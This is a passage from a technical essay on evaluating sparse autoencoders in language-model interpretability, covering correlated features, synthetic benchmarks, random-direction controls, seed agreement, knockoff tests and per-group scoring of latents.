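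Other errors can make co-occurrence and cosine match when they shouldn't. One is the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 is too low. If the latents for two perpendicular features each gain 0.2 of the other feature's direction, the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.38. So when co-occurring latents have similar directions, the cause could be the network, the autoencoder, or both. This makes the clusters in small autoencoders hard to interpret, since narrow autoencoders also show the most hedging.

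Repeating the measurement at several widths and L0 values shows how much the result depends on these settings. But a stable result could still be wrong, because all the autoencoders may share the same bias.

### Labelled properties as a partial way out

Counting co-occurrence with independent labels avoids this problem. Measuring cosines is harder because we still have to estimate a direction for each property. A common method subtracts the average activation without the property from the average with it. For the equal pair in the table, this gives w₁ + 0.49w₂ for feature 1 and w₂ + 0.49w₁ for feature 2, because each feature is much more common when the other is present. Even if the true directions are perpendicular, these estimates have a cosine of 0.80. Weighting the four groups of inputs equally (both features, only feature 1, only feature 2, and neither) removes this error.

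Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, built a dataset in which they could control such correlations. They generated 382,884 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, then increased the correlation between pairs of values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain. They trained probes and autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how well the best single latent or probe tracked each concept.

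Supervised probes did much better than autoencoders. Probes and one type of autoencoder were fairly stable up to a correlation of about 0.5, but beyond that most methods got worse, including supervised ones. In principle, a couple of examples in which two concepts don't vary together are enough to separate them. Since the language models didn't change, the decline must come from the methods or their training data, not from how the models store the concepts. This is good evidence that at least some merging is an error, even if the goal is only to describe the network.

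Mueller and colleagues also steered the models by changing one latent at a time. Most latents affected several concepts, even when the autoencoder's training data had no correlations, although different latents acted on separate subspaces. Side effects from steering therefore don't prove that a latent has merged two features. Later layers may connect the concepts, just as a reader who sees "December" may expect "Christmas".

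Labels are a partial solution because they cover only the properties someone thought to name. A label can also describe the text correctly without matching anything the network represents.

### Benchmarks with known features

In synthetic data, the true features are known by construction. SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is the main synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per input. 10,880 of them form 128 trees in which each parent has four children, at most one of which can be active at a time. A child's value rises and falls with its parent's. Firing rates fall as a power of feature rank, and random correlations link the features.

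The recommended autoencoders have 4,096 latents, too few to represent every feature. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting the features that its latents matched. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain linearly readable information that the autoencoders miss.

Stronger correlations generally improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as we would expect if latents mix correlated features. The effect was small, but the correlations were also weak. The benchmark creates them by giving each feature a hidden Gaussian variable and making the feature fire when that variable is high enough. The published recipe implies a typical correlation of about 0.05 between two of these variables at the standard setting. The generator also rescales large values, so even the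 strongest setting reaches only about 0.08. With a correlation of 0.05, two features that each fire on 1% of inputs co-occur about 1.4 times as often as independence predicts, compared with 50 times in the earlier example. The hierarchy produces much stronger dependence.

The feature directions in SynthSAEBench are random, so features that fire together don't have especially similar directions. A good score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder can separate a pair such as "Christmas" and "December".

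Poor recovery on correlated data may have causes other than correlation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types of sparse autoencoder on 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When firing rates varied widely, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A test of correlation should therefore include a control dataset with the same firing rates but independent features.

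### Are the language-model benchmarks reliable?

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers compare autoencoders on indirect tests, many of them from the SAEBench collection. One of these, spurious correlation removal, should be especially relevant to co-occurring features. Researchers train a biased classifier on data where two concepts always appear together, such as a profession and a gender. They then switch off the autoencoder latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measure how much of the bias disappears.

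*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) concluded that this test should not be used to evaluate autoencoders. When the test switched off 500 latents, scores fell as training progressed, which would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse. On synthetic data, scores were negatively correlated with true quality when many latents were switched off. The paper also found that targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing one concept leaves others intact, is unreliable. The unreliability of both tests may explain why earlier work on weighting Matryoshka losses found that they favoured different weights.

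The most reliable test was to train classifiers on a few latents for 113 tasks, but even this test did not easily distinguish similar autoencoders. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three random seeds each, only 7 of 34 metrics clearly detected differences between the variants. On several other metrics, the best-scoring variant was different for each seed.

### Controls with random directions

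A high score means little if an autoencoder that has learned almost nothing can reach it. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether one can by training autoencoders with some parts fixed at or kept near their random starting values. In the *soft-frozen* version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine with its starting direction had to be at least 0.8. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

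| Version | Variance explained | Classification, one latent | Classification, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering other facts. The soft-frozen version did as well on this test as the fully trained one. Its latents were almost as easy to describe in words, scoring 0.88 against the fully trained version's 0.90.

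Full training helped overall. Its advantage in variance explained was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons across the study's models and layers, and its advantage in single-latent classification was significant in 21. "Soft-frozen" directions can also change substantially, despite the name. A direction at the cosine limit of 0.8 has turned by 37° from its starting point, and 36% of its squared length can lie along a learned direction. But with a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces that share to about 10%, the scores were still 0.64 for single-latent classification and 0.68 for causal editing.

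These controls show that ordinary scores can't establish that the learned directions are right. They are also easy to add to other tests. If a fully trained autoencoder separates correlated features no better than a soft-frozen one, its training has not solved the problem of separating them.

### Agreement across training seeds

Another check is to train the same autoencoder from several random seeds and match the latents across runs by cosine similarity. Matches that arise by chance have low similarity. In SynthSAEBench, for example, which has 16,384 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, a direction's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15.

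However, cosine alone can understate agreement. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared latents across three seeds of a dictionary trained on a language model. One latent for animal nouns had a cosine of 0.97 with its match in each of the other runs. Another latent had cosines of only 0.65 and 0.79, but the examples that activated it most strongly followed the same pattern in all three runs. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 autoencoders of different widths and found that cosines above 0.5 were closely related to similarity of firing (R² = 0.87). Comparing firing patterns as well as directions is therefore useful, especially when cosines are moderate.

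When features are correlated, different training runs can learn different directions that span the same subspace. For example, if two features always fire together, one run may learn w₁ and w₂ while another learns two directions rotated by 45° in the same plane. The best matches between the runs then have a cosine of only 0.71, but comparing the spans of small groups of latents would show that the plane is the same.

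Agreement across seeds doesn't show that the latents are correct. Absorption and hedging lower the training loss, so the same errors may appear with every seed. Seed tests are therefore better for finding unstable latents than for confirming that stable ones are correct.

### Knockoff tests

With thousands of latents, some will seem related to any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with *knockoffs*, artificial variables that imitate the latents but carry no extra information about the label. The test has four steps:

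1. Create a knockoff for each latent, with the same correlations with the other latents as the original has.
2. Train a classifier that can use both the latents and their knockoffs.
3. Score each latent by the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff.
4. Select latents with scores above a threshold t, chosen so that one plus the number of scores at or below −t is at most 10% of the number selected.

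A latent that adds nothing is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of large negative scores is an estimate of how many large positive scores are false.

Enkhbayar applied the test to the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 movie-review sentences with sentiment labels. The test selected 129 latents at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

Knockoffs allow latents to depend on one another in any way, but the method needs an accurate model of that dependence. Enkhbayar uses a Gaussian approximation, but also describes the guarantee as requiring no normality assumption. Sparse latents are usually zero and, in a ReLU autoencoder, never negative, so a Gaussian with the same correlations does not reproduce which latents fire together. The false discovery rate for these latents may therefore exceed the 10% target.

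Strong correlation also makes the test less sensitive. If every latent has variance 1 and just one pair has a correlation of 0.99, Enkhbayar's construction gives all 512 knockoffs a correlation of at least 0.98 with their originals, which makes real latents hard to distinguish from their copies. Constructions that treat each latent separately can limit this problem to the correlated pair.

The test also checks whether a latent adds information beyond the other latents. If two latents always fire together in fixed proportion, neither adds anything to the other, even if both track sentiment perfectly. Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the latents are noise or spurious therefore goes too far, since some may be redundant or hard to detect. Conversely, a latent that mixes two features can pass easily if either is related to the label. Knockoffs can help control false associations with a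 label, but they don't show that a latent represents a single feature.

### Scoring the inputs where correlated features separate

The most direct way to test whether a latent has merged two features is to score it separately on inputs where only one of them is active. Averages over all inputs include too few of these cases to reveal the problem. Suppose two features each fire on 10,000 of a million tokens, including 9,500 on which both fire. The table shows three faulty detectors for feature 1, all correct when neither feature is active.

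| Detector for feature 1 | Both active (9,500) | Only feature 1 (500) | Only feature 2 (500) | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires when either is active | correct | correct | wrong | 0.976 |
| Fires only when both are active | correct | wrong | correct | 0.974 |
| Fires when feature 2 is active | correct | wrong | wrong | 0.950 |

The first two match the average score of the supervised probes on SynthSAEBench. The third detects the wrong feature but still has an F1 of 0.95. All three have a per-token accuracy of at least 99.9%.

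The inputs in each group should be chosen by label or written for that group, because using the latents to choose them would make the test circular again. With 100 inputs in a group, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most five percentage points. The lowest of the four group scores is more informative than their average. Comparing the size of the latent's response in each group also helps, since a partly mixed latent may fire weakly for the wrong feature without crossing a threshold.

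A probe trained on equal numbers of examples from each group provides a baseline for the latents. If the probe separates the features on new examples and the latents don't, the autoencoder has lost information that the layer contains. If both fail, the layer may have merged the features, and a merged latent may be the best available description of what the layer represents.

In a strict hierarchy, the child never fires without the parent, so the child-only group is empty, and absorption shows up in the group where both features are active. If a parent fires 100,000 times, 10,000 of them with a particular child, a parent latent that misses all 10,000 still has an F1 of 0.95. Scoring the parent latent separately on each child's inputs reveals these misses. Checking the child's own direction still requires intervening on the activations.
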